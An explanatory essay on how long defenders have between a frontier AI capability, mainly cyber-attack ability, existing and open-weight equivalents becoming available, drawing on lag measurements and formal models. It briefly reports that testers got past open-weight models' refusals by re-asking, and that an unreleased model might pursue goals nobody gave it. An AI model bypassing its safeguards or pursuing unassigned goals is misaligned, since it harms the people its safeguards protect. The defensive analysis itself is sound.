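# When defenders learn of an AI capability and when the capability exists

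## What the lag between frontier and widely available AI is

The lag between frontier and widely available AI is the time between when one of the most capable AI models can first do something and when a model that anyone can obtain can do it too. Most estimates published in 2026 put it between three and eight months. People are interested in the lag mainly because they worry about misuse. If a new model can break into computer networks, defenders could prepare during the months before criminals get an equivalent. Defenders here are anyone who can act to reduce the harm, such as software vendors, hospitals, banks, regulators and security agencies. How many of those months they can use depends on when they learn of the capability, and the published estimates don't include that date.

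A *capability* here is a specified task that an AI system can carry out at a stated level of reliability and cost. For example, "completes this simulated network attack in six runs out of ten, for under $100 a run" describes a capability, while "good at hacking" is too vague. Finding out whether a model has a capability requires *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use.

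A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Nearly all are *closed*, meaning the developer keeps the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) on its own servers, and outsiders send requests and receive answers. Access to closed models tends to widen in stages. The developer's own staff and systems use the model first (internal use), then sometimes selected outside organisations (restricted release), and then paying customers or the general public (general release). Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can add *safeguards* such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse and banning accounts.

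An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. This lets a hospital, for example, use a model without sending patient data elsewhere, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. But the developer permanently gives up control of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met few obstacles when it tried recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but the testers got round this by asking again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so their comparison with Anthropic's own models deserves some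 caution. Their finding about GLM-5.3 does fit what AISI saw in other open-weight models.

### Why a capability spreads once someone has reached it

The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but matching any particular past model costs less each year because training methods improve and chips get faster. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 using computing that cost at least $4.6 million, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 took.

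Running costs differ too. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. At list prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

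The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a government can follow the frontier by watching a handful of developers with enormous computing clusters, but to keep one fixed capability away from everybody, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the price drops. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon shrank every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

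### Adaptation, and Toner's buffer

If the spread is hard to stop, the alternative is to make it less harmful. Bernardi and colleagues call this *adaptation* and define it as lowering the harm that society can expect "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as fixed and changes the rest of society. Refusing to build a model, delaying its release or adding safeguards all change what people can get hold of, so Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions instead. They compare the distinction, roughly, to the one between cutting emissions and building sea walls in climate policy.

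The framework traces an AI capability through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation can intervene at any of the last three. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a firm's employees into giving up passwords. The firm can make its staff's names and addresses harder to find, so that the attempt takes more work (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such messages and limit who may open sensitive files, so that the attempt fails (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the firm's servers can make the stolen material less valuable (remedy). All of these measures take time to arrange. Adaptation can be proactive or can react to harm that has already appeared, and only proactive adaptation benefits from a warning.

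Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier and widely available models as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period "when we know what bad actors will soon be able to use AI for". She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models out of malicious hands through chip controls, security for model weights and technical safeguards. She accepts these measures as ways to buy time, but not as a permanent solution. During the buffer, governments and companies could warn operators of critical infrastructure and help them rework their security, build frontier models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as sketches and says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

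She also acknowledges that it could fail. The buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Somebody may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

Toner's definition combines the gap between frontier and widely available models, which researchers can measure, with the period in which "we know" about a capability. The two coincide only if people learn of the capability when the frontier model arrives. They could learn of it sooner, since Toner starts the buffer at a clear forecast of the capability, or much later. "We" also includes people who learn at different times, such as an engineer at the developer and a security manager at a small hospital.

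### How researchers measure the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to take a new open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to an index of general ability and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The gap can also be measured in ability at a single date. In June 2026, the best closed model scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2.

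Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag more carefully. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the latest date on which the frontier was not yet significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap for each day is the number of days since that date, and the published lag is the average of these gaps.

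Three scores from Epoch's table show how this works. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. If these were the only models and the scores were exact, Kimi K2.6 would be level with the frontier as it stood until 17 November, the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release. Its gap on release day would be 154 days, or about five months. Counting from GPT-5's release instead would give 256 days. The gap would then grow by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

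The scores are uncertain, so Epoch re-estimates them many times from resampled benchmark results. It uses a generous test, counting an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag by this test is four months, or 8 ECI points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If the open model's central estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. Epoch had earlier found a lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. Since the choice of test alone changes the 2026 figure by two months, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

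Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that outside hosting companies may run open models badly and so exaggerate the gap on private tests. The second reason, which bears directly on defenders, is that the index covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

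AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. The lower end is based on 70 narrow tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking software apart to see how it works. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, so it trailed by four months.

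The upper end comes from simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI considers this the weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The ranges also contain no active defenders. Other open models can lag by more than seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier.

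AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its evidence suggests that the lag in hacking ability has shrunk. It warned against assuming this trend would continue, because two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever observed.

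Later measurements of the lag differ. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry (October 2026), estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of Epoch's index for cyber tasks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

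A single model can lag by different amounts on different measures. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on narrow cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put it about eight months behind on a broad measure. The lag on a specific task matters more to a defender than the average lag. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, so Kimi K3 had not yet caught up on that capability. On "The Last Ones", however, it completed the whole attack once in ten tries, compared with six or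 seven for the strongest closed model. Whether it had caught up on this task depends on how reliable an attacker needs it to be, and an attacker who can try ten times may not need much reliability.

What counts as "widely available" also depends on the hardware someone can use. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip is much more than four months behind the leaders. A criminal with a gaming computer therefore waits longer for the same capability than a well-funded group that can rent a data centre.

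### What release dates leave out

All these figures are versions of what can be called the *nominal lag*, the published interval between a frontier model and a widely available equivalent. Both Epoch and AISI date models by their release, but a release date can be ambiguous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access.

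Neither method includes the date when a developer's model first reached the capability, which may be well before release, or the date when any defender learned of it. A vendor that learns of a capability three months into a five-month lag has only two months to act, but the published lag is five months regardless of when the vendor learns.

Defenders' usable time might begin at any of four dates. The earliest is internal training, when the capability already exists but perhaps nobody outside the developer can know about it. At public release, everyone can learn that the model exists, and if it is closed, attackers can try it subject to whatever safeguards the developer has added. Published evaluation results give defenders test evidence of what the model can do, but some time after the testers had it. The first observed abuse is the hardest evidence to dismiss, but by then at least one attacker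 already has the capability.

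## From nominal lag to usable window: the dates and the arithmetic

Those four dates belong to a longer sequence of at least ten events that can occur between the training of a new capability and the first public report of its abuse. The table lists these events in the order one might expect, with a date for each, for a hypothetical capability of breaking into a common type of hospital network in six out of ten attempts.

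| Event | What happens | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trained in | A model in training can do the task for the first time | 0 |
| Internal demonstration | The developer's staff test for the capability and find it | 1 |
| Private warning | The developer tells selected defenders | 2 |
| Announcement | The developer tells the public about the model | 3 |
| General release | Customers can use the model, with safeguards | 4 |
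| Public evaluation | An independent tester publishes results | 6 |
| Access without safeguards | Anyone can download an equivalent open-weight model | 10 |
| First abuse | An attacker uses the capability on a real target | 11 |
| Detection | Somebody recognises the attack and the part AI played in it | 12 |
| Publicity | Other defenders can read about the attack | 13 |

### Which dates can change places

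A capability has to exist before anyone can demonstrate or abuse it, abuse has to happen before anyone can detect it, and publicity has to follow detection. Almost everything else about the order of these events can vary.

Developers may release a model's weights on the day they announce it or months later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives both dates for five open-weight models. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. Kimi K3's came out 11 days later, although customers could use the hosted model at once, and those for the largest version of GPT-2 came out after 264 days. Selected defenders may also use a model before it is announced. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that large American technology firms were using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

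Access without safeguards can come before general release. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama leaked online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. A thief could also copy a model from the developer's servers before it is announced. The internal demonstration can also come late. If the developer never tests for a capability, or elicits it poorly, its staff may first hear of it from an outside tester or an attacker's victim. A warning can come before month 0 if it is a forecast.

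Computer security has a precedent for reasoning about such orders. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is an American organisation that helps researchers and vendors handle newly found software flaws. Its *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) treats the history of a flaw as a sequence of six events, each of which happens once. They include the vendor learning of the flaw, users receiving a fix, the public learning of the flaw, and attacks. CERT/CC's *reasoning over histories* gives how often one event would precede another if every possible next event were equally likely. The vendor would know of the flaw before the attacks in three histories out of four, but users would have the fix before the public knew in fewer than one in 25. These are calculated baselines, not observations of real cases, but they suggest that the order defenders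 would most like is unlikely to occur unless someone works for it.

The last three dates in the table are easy to confuse because public records often contain only one of them. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected dates for 3,758 software flaws with evidence of exploitation and could assign an exploitation date to 3,756 of them. For 2,401 of these, the date was the day a catalogue of exploited flaws listed the flaw. Another 875 dates came from first-hand observation, nearly all by honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a whole batch, so exploitation had begun earlier, often by years.

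Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore treat an exploitation date as, at best, the latest day exploitation could have begun. An analyst who uses the first recorded abuse to estimate when attackers gained an AI capability will tend to choose too late a date and so overestimate how much time defenders had. Records of when defenders learned are even poorer, and none of the 3,758 flaws had a public date for the first report to the vendor.

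### The window and the margin

The arithmetic needs four quantities:

- E (existence) is the day on which a model first has the capability.
- K, the date of knowledge, is the day on which a particular defender has information specific and credible enough to act on.
- U is the first day on which the attackers of concern can use the capability.
- N, the adaptation time, is how long the defender needs, once informed, to put protection in place.

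From these follow:

- total lag = U − E
- usable window = U − K
- margin = U − K − N
- share of the lag consumed = (K − E) / (U − E)

With a positive margin, the protection is ready before the attackers are. With a negative one, the attackers get there first.

Suppose a hospital group needs five months to protect its network, and the attackers it worries about have to wait for the open-weight model in month 10. The total lag is ten months. The next table shows how many months the hospital group has from each of the four starting points.

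| The hospital learns from | K | Usable window | Margin | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal training | 0 | 10 | +5 | 0% |
| General release | 4 | 6 | +1 | 40% |
| Published evaluation | 6 | 4 | −1 | 60% |
| First abuse, once public | 13 | −3 | −8 | 130% |

The lag is twice as long as the hospital needs, but a hospital that waits for published test results still finishes a month too late. To finish in time, it must learn of the capability by U − N, which here is month 5. No real hospital could match the first row, since even the developer's staff don't find the capability until month 1. In the last row, the share consumed is above 100% because the attackers already had the capability when the hospital heard of it.

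Each defender has its own K. The firm that makes the hospital's software may be among those warned in month 2, which would give it a window of eight months. That helps the hospital only if the firm finishes the fix early enough for the hospital to install it.

N therefore often consists of several people's work in sequence. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the contest over a software flaw as a race between two sequences of steps. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw, build a working exploit and use it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old software with the new. Because the attacker's sequence is shorter, releasing a more capable model to both sides on the same day leaves the attacker's advantage intact. Landolt and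 colleagues find that defenders do better if they get the model first. Their numbers for what each model can do come from a panel of language models, so the effect sizes are less certain than the argument about the two sequences.

In their model, the share of protected machines grows steadily after the patch ships, and the damage from an attack falls with it. With a slightly negative margin, defenders therefore still prevent some of the damage, but not all of it. If the hospital spends three months preparing and then two months installing the protection at an even pace, a margin of −1 month means that half its machines are protected when the attackers arrive. Installation is also the hardest stage to measure. Mosk could see when vendors fixed flaws but not whether or when users installed the patches.

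### Why the internal period comes off only once

In the invented case, the closed model came out in month 4 and the open-weight equivalent in month 10, so the nominal lag is six months. A defender who learned of the capability at release had all six. The developer had the capability for four months before release, but subtracting those months from the nominal lag would wrongly leave defenders with two, because the nominal lag starts at release. The four months can be subtracted only from the total lag of ten months, which also gives six.

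Any delay between the release and the defender's date of knowledge has to be subtracted from the nominal lag, while a warning before release adds to the defender's time. AISI describes its lag of four to seven months as preparation time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". The figure fits a defender who learns of the capability on release day and worries about attackers who will use open weights.

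Bonhomme and Dulaunoy faced a similar problem with software flaws. They define each interval by exactly one start and one end, and do not substitute another date when one is missing, because the results would no longer be comparable. The same rule helps here, since a figure of "six months" means little unless its author says which two dates it connects.

Defenders can still lose time because of the internal period, but only compared with being told earlier. Suppose the developer tells everyone in month 1, and the hospital acts then instead of waiting for the release in month 4. If the open-weight model still arrives in month 10, the hospital has nine months instead of six. But the news might also encourage rivals to copy the capability. If their model arrives in month 7, the hospital again has six months, and if it arrives in month 6, the hospital has only five. In general, the gain is the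 number of months by which K moves earlier minus the number by which U does. A confidential warning to a few vendors may gain more time than a public announcement, because fewer potential copiers hear it.

Holding a model back can also shorten the nominal lag. If rivals work independently and will publish in month 10 whatever happens, a developer that delays its release from month 4 to month 7 reduces the nominal lag from six months to three. The three-month figure already reflects the three-month delay, so subtracting the delay again would be the same mistake.

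Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer, one for each term of U − K. Limited restrictions on the spread of a model make U later, and better forecasting makes K earlier.

### One capability, several values of U

So far the attackers have all had to wait for open weights, but others may have quicker routes. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency steals the model's weights in month 3, and a criminal group finds a way round the hosted model's safeguards in month 5. Anyone who can rent enough servers can run the open-weight equivalent in month 10, while someone with a gaming computer has to wait until month 18 for a smaller version. The hospital learns of the capability at general release, in month 4, and still needs five months.

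| Attacker's route | U | Usable window | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| Misuse of the hosted model | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Open weights on rented servers | 10 | 6 | +1 |
| Open weights on a gaming computer | 18 | 14 | +9 |

The hospital learns of the capability six months too late for one attacker and nine months early for another, so the row that matters depends on which attackers it has reason to fear. A small hospital probably has to worry more about extortionists than about a foreign intelligence agency, while a power grid operator has to take both seriously.

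The routes also differ in how long access lasts. The criminal group may lose its access once the developer notices it, but attackers who have stolen or downloaded the weights keep theirs.

### Commey's model: what if the dates are uncertain?

A defender rarely knows U in advance and may have only a rough idea of N. Commey therefore replaces the fixed dates with probabilities. In one policy the paper compares, a developer gives its model to selected defenders first and releases it to the public after a fixed period. Meanwhile, the defenders try to put protection in place, and a sophisticated adversary tries to obtain an adequate substitute for the model. The defenders gain a head start only if they finish before the adversary succeeds and before the model is released to the public.

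The model has three inputs. T is the length of the window in years, m is the rate at which the defenders deploy protection, and s is the rate at which the adversary obtains a substitute. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of half a year. The rates are constant, so someone who has already waited four months is no closer to finishing than someone who has just begun. The adversary may obtain a substitute by several routes, including theft, a leak, access bought through intermediaries, a rival's release, or distillation (training another model on the hosted model's answers). The rates for independent routes add up, so if theft had a rate of 0.2 a year and all the other routes together 0.75, s would be 0.95.

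The probability of a head start takes three steps to derive:

1. The chance that the defenders finish in a very short interval dt at time t is m × exp(−mt) × dt, where exp is the exponential function.
2. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute at time t is exp(−st).
3. If the two processes are independent, the chance of both is the product, m × exp(−(m+s)t) × dt. Adding this up over every moment from 0 to T gives the result.

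**P = m/(m+s) × (1 − exp(−(m+s)T))**

The fraction m/(m+s) is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversary if there were no public release. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one side has finished by the release.

Commey's baseline value for s is 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of just over a year. With an illustrative m of 2 and a window of half a year, the fraction is 2/2.95, or 0.678, and the bracket is 1 − exp(−1.475), or 0.771. Their product is 0.52, so the selected defenders have roughly an even chance of a head start.

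Now suppose the defenders learn of the capability three months into the window. The chance that the adversary doesn't yet have a substitute is exp(−0.95 × 0.25), or 0.79. A quarter of a year remains, and the formula gives 0.35 for a window of that length, so the overall chance falls from 0.52 to 0.79 × 0.35, or 0.28. Most of the fall comes from the shorter window, and the rest from the possibility that the adversary obtained a substitute before the defenders learned of the capability. With Commey's own baseline of m = 2.5, the same delay reduces the chance from 0.60 to 0.33.

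Those three months are hard to make up afterwards. If the developer postpones the public release by three months, the late defenders again have half a year, but their chance recovers only to 0.41 because the adversary may already have a head start. If they instead work twice as fast (m = 4) and the release date stays the same, their chance rises to 0.45. Both are below the 0.52 of ordinary defenders who heard at the beginning.

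A long window can also be nearly useless. In Commey's example of slow defenders (m = 0.5) and a fast adversary (s = 4), a full year of exclusive access gives the defenders an 11% chance of a head start, and a longer window could never raise that chance above one in nine.

The assumption of constant rates probably makes late knowledge look less harmful than it often is. With m = 2, the defenders have a 15% chance of finishing within a month, which seems optimistic for a hospital that has to test every change before applying it to patient equipment. If deployment instead always took exactly four months, defenders who learned at once would finish two months before the public release, and the chance that the adversary had no substitute by then would be 0.73. Defenders who learned three months late would finish in month 7, after the release, so their chance would be zero.

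Commey also assumes that the developer keeps to its announced date and that an actor has either an adequate substitute or nothing. Because the waiting times are independent, the model leaves out common shocks, such as a new technique that speeds up both defenders and attackers. It treats deployment as a single event and omits patches that don't work, uneven installation and leaks from the selected defenders. All the rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, or how long defenders need to turn access into working protection. AISI's lag can't simply stand in for the adversary's waiting time, because a gap between release dates doesn't show when a particular attacker could use an equivalent.

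Defenders outside the selected group may be worse off than the attackers. At Commey's baseline, they obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of about 17 months. The sophisticated adversary's rate is 0.95 a year, an average wait of less than 13 months, so the adversary obtains one first with a probability of 0.95/1.65, or 58%. On these numbers, keeping the model closed delays a typical hospital more than it delays a well-funded attacker. Publishing the weights would also help many less skilled attackers who had no other route, so Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish them.

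Commey calculated which policy gave the best overall result for each of 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate open-weight release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders access first in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Permanently controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

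## Internal training as the start: when a capability exists and who can know it

The argument for counting defenders' time from internal training is that a capability exists once a trained model has it, even if nobody outside the company has heard of the model, and that rivals using similar methods may be only months from the same result. Defenders could therefore use the time from then on to prepare, and they lose every week that passes before they hear of the capability.

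Some of the danger begins before a model is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three ways in which an unreleased model could harm people outside the company: a thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, also argues that the public needs to know about new capabilities to prepare for them. Its example is an image generator without safeguards whose pictures look like photographs. People can distrust images offered as evidence if they know the generator exists, but otherwise they may be fooled. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* similarly argues that the national security implications start when a company trains a model, not when it releases one.

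Defenders can use this date, however, only if somebody can identify it and tell them.

### Latent, elicited and reliable capabilities

A model can "have" a capability in at least three senses. The capability is *latent* if the model's parameters are good enough for the task but nobody has yet found the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring it out. It is *elicited* when somebody has got the model to do the task at least once, perhaps with great effort. It is *reliable* when the model succeeds at a stated rate and an affordable price, in a set-up that other people could copy. Even for a single model, the dates when a capability becomes latent, elicited and reliable can be months apart.

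The date when a capability first appears in training is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and that, unless noted otherwise, the card's results come from the final one. An earlier snapshot may have managed the same tasks, so a test result gives only the latest date on which the capability could have first appeared. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's exploitation dates have the same limitation.

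How far a model gets also depends on how much its testers spend, because language models process text in *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and customers pay by the token. For its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI plotted how many steps each model completed against the tokens it used, up to 100 million per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so testers with a smaller budget could have concluded that the two models were equally capable.

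AISI could not tell from these curves whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software around the model might get it further without any change to its parameters. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

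Comparisons between models may be more stable than the models' scores. AISI first tested models on 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, allowing 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it later used all 96 and allowed 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models.

The cost of a success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that completes the attack once in ten tries costs $850 per success, and one that completes it six times in ten costs about $142. An attacker who runs the less reliable model ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts might alert a real company, but AISI's simulated networks have no penalty for setting off alarms.

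Anyone who measures a lag therefore has to use the same threshold at both ends. Suppose a closed model first succeeds at a task in January, at a rate of one in forty tries, and reaches six in ten in April. Open-weight models reach the same two rates in August and November. The lag is seven months at either threshold. It would appear to be ten months if measured from the closed model's first success to the open-weight models' reliable performance, and four months if measured from the closed model's reliable performance to the open-weight models' first success.

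### Could small models already do it?

In April 2026, security researchers began arguing over whether older models already had a capability credited to a new frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that the model could find *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. It had published several examples, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

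Within two days, Fort, the founder of the security firm AISLE, had tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on some of the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI had released the year before, worked it out in full. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B labelled the code secure.

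But Fort had already done the searching. He cut the flawed function out of the operating system, explained where its input came from and often added a hint, such as a suggestion to think about numbers that wrap around. Each model then answered without running any code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a system looking for unknown flaws may have to start with hundreds of thousands of files and no hints. Fort acknowledges this limitation and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous search. He replies that well-designed software narrows the search in much the same way before it queries the model about a particular function.

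A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. Fort ran both versions three times through each model. For the six models with complete results, he found:

| Model | Reported a flaw in the flawed code | Reported a flaw in the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
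| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three of the six reported a flaw in both versions every time, so their reports gave no information about whether this code was flawed. Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter in a real search. If a program has 10,000 functions and one flaw, a model that catches the flaw but also reports a third of the sound functions gives its users more than 3,300 false alarms to check. The corrected function is unusually hard to judge because it looks so much like the flawed one, and three runs are very few. Still, the test makes the "eight out of eight" result much less impressive.

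Building a working attack was a further step. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so the model spread them over 15 separate requests. When Fort described the space problem to the small models, none produced this solution, though several gave others, which he did not test.

Fort's company, AISLE, builds its own system for finding flaws, and his conclusion that the advantage lies in the system around the model favours such companies. Anthropic, by contrast, has an interest in presenting its own model as exceptional. Fort says that AISLE's system, which uses models from several developers, has found over 180 externally confirmed flaws since mid-2025. This is better evidence than the tests on isolated functions because AISLE was looking for unknown flaws in live projects. It doesn't show how much of the work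 AISLE's experts did, and it concerns finding and fixing flaws more than exploiting them. In the comments beneath *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* on LessWrong, Fort argued that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-days and sometimes surpasses it. The essay's writer granted that AISLE had a useful product but maintained the objection to the study.

Others have made similar claims. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported a second study alongside Fort's. In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) described a researcher who reproduced frontier findings with commercial models, using a workflow built on IronCurtain, his own open-source framework. He attributes the capability to both the models and the software that directs them. However, anyone who reproduces a published finding already knows there is something to find.

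Much of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one capability. The first is explaining what is wrong with a given function. Months before Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download a model that did this for at least some flaws. The second is searching an operating system unaided and turning the flaws found into a working attack, which Fort doesn't claim to have shown that small models can do. An attacker with the expertise to narrow the search might not have needed to wait for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. For such an attacker, the usable date may fall before Mythos Preview's training date, which would make the lag negative.

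### What developers know about their own models

Even a developer with the model on its own servers may not know what the model can do. Companies train models to write and repair software, and finding weaknesses in software takes many of the same skills. A model can therefore become able to attack software without anyone intending it, and the developer finds out only by testing for that ability.

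Developers have been surprised before. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. Buck adds that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people, including employees of American AI companies, expected. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) mentions that OpenAI's o1 exploited software bugs in ways its creators had not anticipated.

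Early signs can be too general to help defenders. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw indications of very strong general abilities, and it was concerned enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. But the review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic says its evidence of a leap in hacking ability came from testing. A software vendor can do little with the news that a model is unusually capable unless it also learns something specific, such as that the model can break into a particular browser. Only news that specific is enough to set a date of knowledge. METR recommends that developers forecast capabilities before training and test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, which would shorten the time between the general signs and the specific evidence.

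Buck notes that AI companies also keep some information from their own staff. He guesses that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider does not.

### How long models stay internal

The research on internal models agrees that there is usually a delay before release, but has few precise figures for it. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, write that companies use their most powerful systems for months before the public can. Their report came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, also for IAPS, give some individual cases. The known intervals connect different pairs of events:

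| Model | Interval | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 7 months | end of pretraining | release | Buck |
| o1 | 10 months | earliest known date of the "Q*" project | release | Buck |
| o3 | 4 months | public announcement | release | America First Policy Institute |
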